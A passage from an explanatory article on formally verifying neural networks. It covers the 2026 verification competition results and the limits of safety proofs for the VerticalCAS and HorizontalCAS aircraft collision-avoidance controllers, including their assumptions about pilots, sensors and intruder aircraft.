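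α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, came first in 2026. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second, and PyRAT came third.

The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters, in problems designed to test the verifiers, to 138 million, for an image classifier. A controller for stabilising a simulated drone has 275, and an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because some questions about the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The 186 ACAS Xu questions have a total time limit of six hours, an average of just under two minutes each. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property in the table above.

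Some tools in the competition do not always give a proof. SobolBox, which came 12th, evaluates the network at many inputs and may report that a property holds without ruling out every counterexample. NNV, which came fifth, has an option for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Rounding also complicates the comparison. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another presented an accepted counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to lie exactly within the stated region. If the output misses the conditions for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool that presented it still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property. Such cases are likely near a switch, where two advisories have almost the same score.

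Closed-loop verification still deals with much smaller problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between four tools on the same 12 systems as the year before. One system is VerticalCAS, whose networks each have five layers of 20 units. Another is a car following a second car, a system with six state variables. Its controller also has five layers of 20 units, and the tools have to show that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes.

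Some of these problems start from a very small region. In one, a vehicle has to drive about ten units to a target from anywhere in a square 0.05 units wide. If an obstacle stood in the way, the controller might pass it on the same side from every start in such a square, and a proof would then not show what the controller does at the boundary where it switches sides. The 2019 proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS covered every encounter within the range they analysed, including those at such boundaries.

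### What the proofs assume

The main proofs assume that the system knows the intruder's position exactly, and the HorizontalCAS result with 5% errors shows how much they depend on this assumption. Verifying a controller that uses camera images is also difficult, because nobody can list all the images a camera might produce. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway, replaces the camera with a network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof about the controller and this network together covers only the images the network can generate, which may not include images affected by real glare or a dirty lens.

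The proofs also assume limits on how the pilot responds. For VerticalCAS, the proof holds if the vertical acceleration stays within 5 feet per second squared of the assumed value, and fails at 6. This covers all the responses to climb and descent advisories that the designers considered when they computed the scores, but not the full range for "clear of conflict". HorizontalCAS has much less margin. Its first proof requires the aircraft to turn at exactly the assumed rate. After retraining the networks to give more warnings, Julian and Kochenderfer could allow deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, whereas the designers allowed for 0.5 in weak turns and 1 in strong ones.

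The old proof also no longer applies after retraining, because it covered the old weights. A program that checks each plan during operation, such as the one by Hose and colleagues, can stay in place when the network changes, though it too depends on an accurate model.

The assumption about the intruder's behaviour is the hardest to justify, because the designer does not control the intruder. The VerticalCAS proof assumes that the intruder flies level. The first HorizontalCAS proof assumes that it flies straight at 185 feet per second, while the equipped aircraft flies at 200. When Julian and Kochenderfer made the speeds equal, they could no longer prove safety. If the intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the equipped aircraft, this method cannot guarantee safety, because the intruder could chase the equipped aircraft until the two come too close.

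The proofs also consider only one intruder. When there are several, systems like ACAS X use the scores for each intruder to choose a single advisory. That advisory may differ from the one assumed in the proof for any given intruder, so proofs for each pair of aircraft do not cover encounters with several intruders.
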